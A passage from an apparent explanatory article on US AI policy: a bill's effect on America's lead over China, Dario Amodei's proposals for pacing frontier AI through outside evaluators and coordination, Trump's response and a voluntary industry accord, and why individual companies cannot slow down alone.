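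Data centres could still open under this bill, so the United States might keep its compute lead. But Chinese developers could match today's best American models in four to eight months if they kept up their usual pace. They would probably take longer to surpass those models, because they would have no newer American models to copy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development without banning it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

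Trump refused to slow AI development, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). But he later signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits.

Coordination is the hardest of Amodei's steps to take without the government. Even if the United States is six months ahead of China, no single company can use that whole lead to slow down. If Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI, it can do about a month of extra testing before it loses customers to OpenAI. American companies could use more of the national lead only if they slowed down together.
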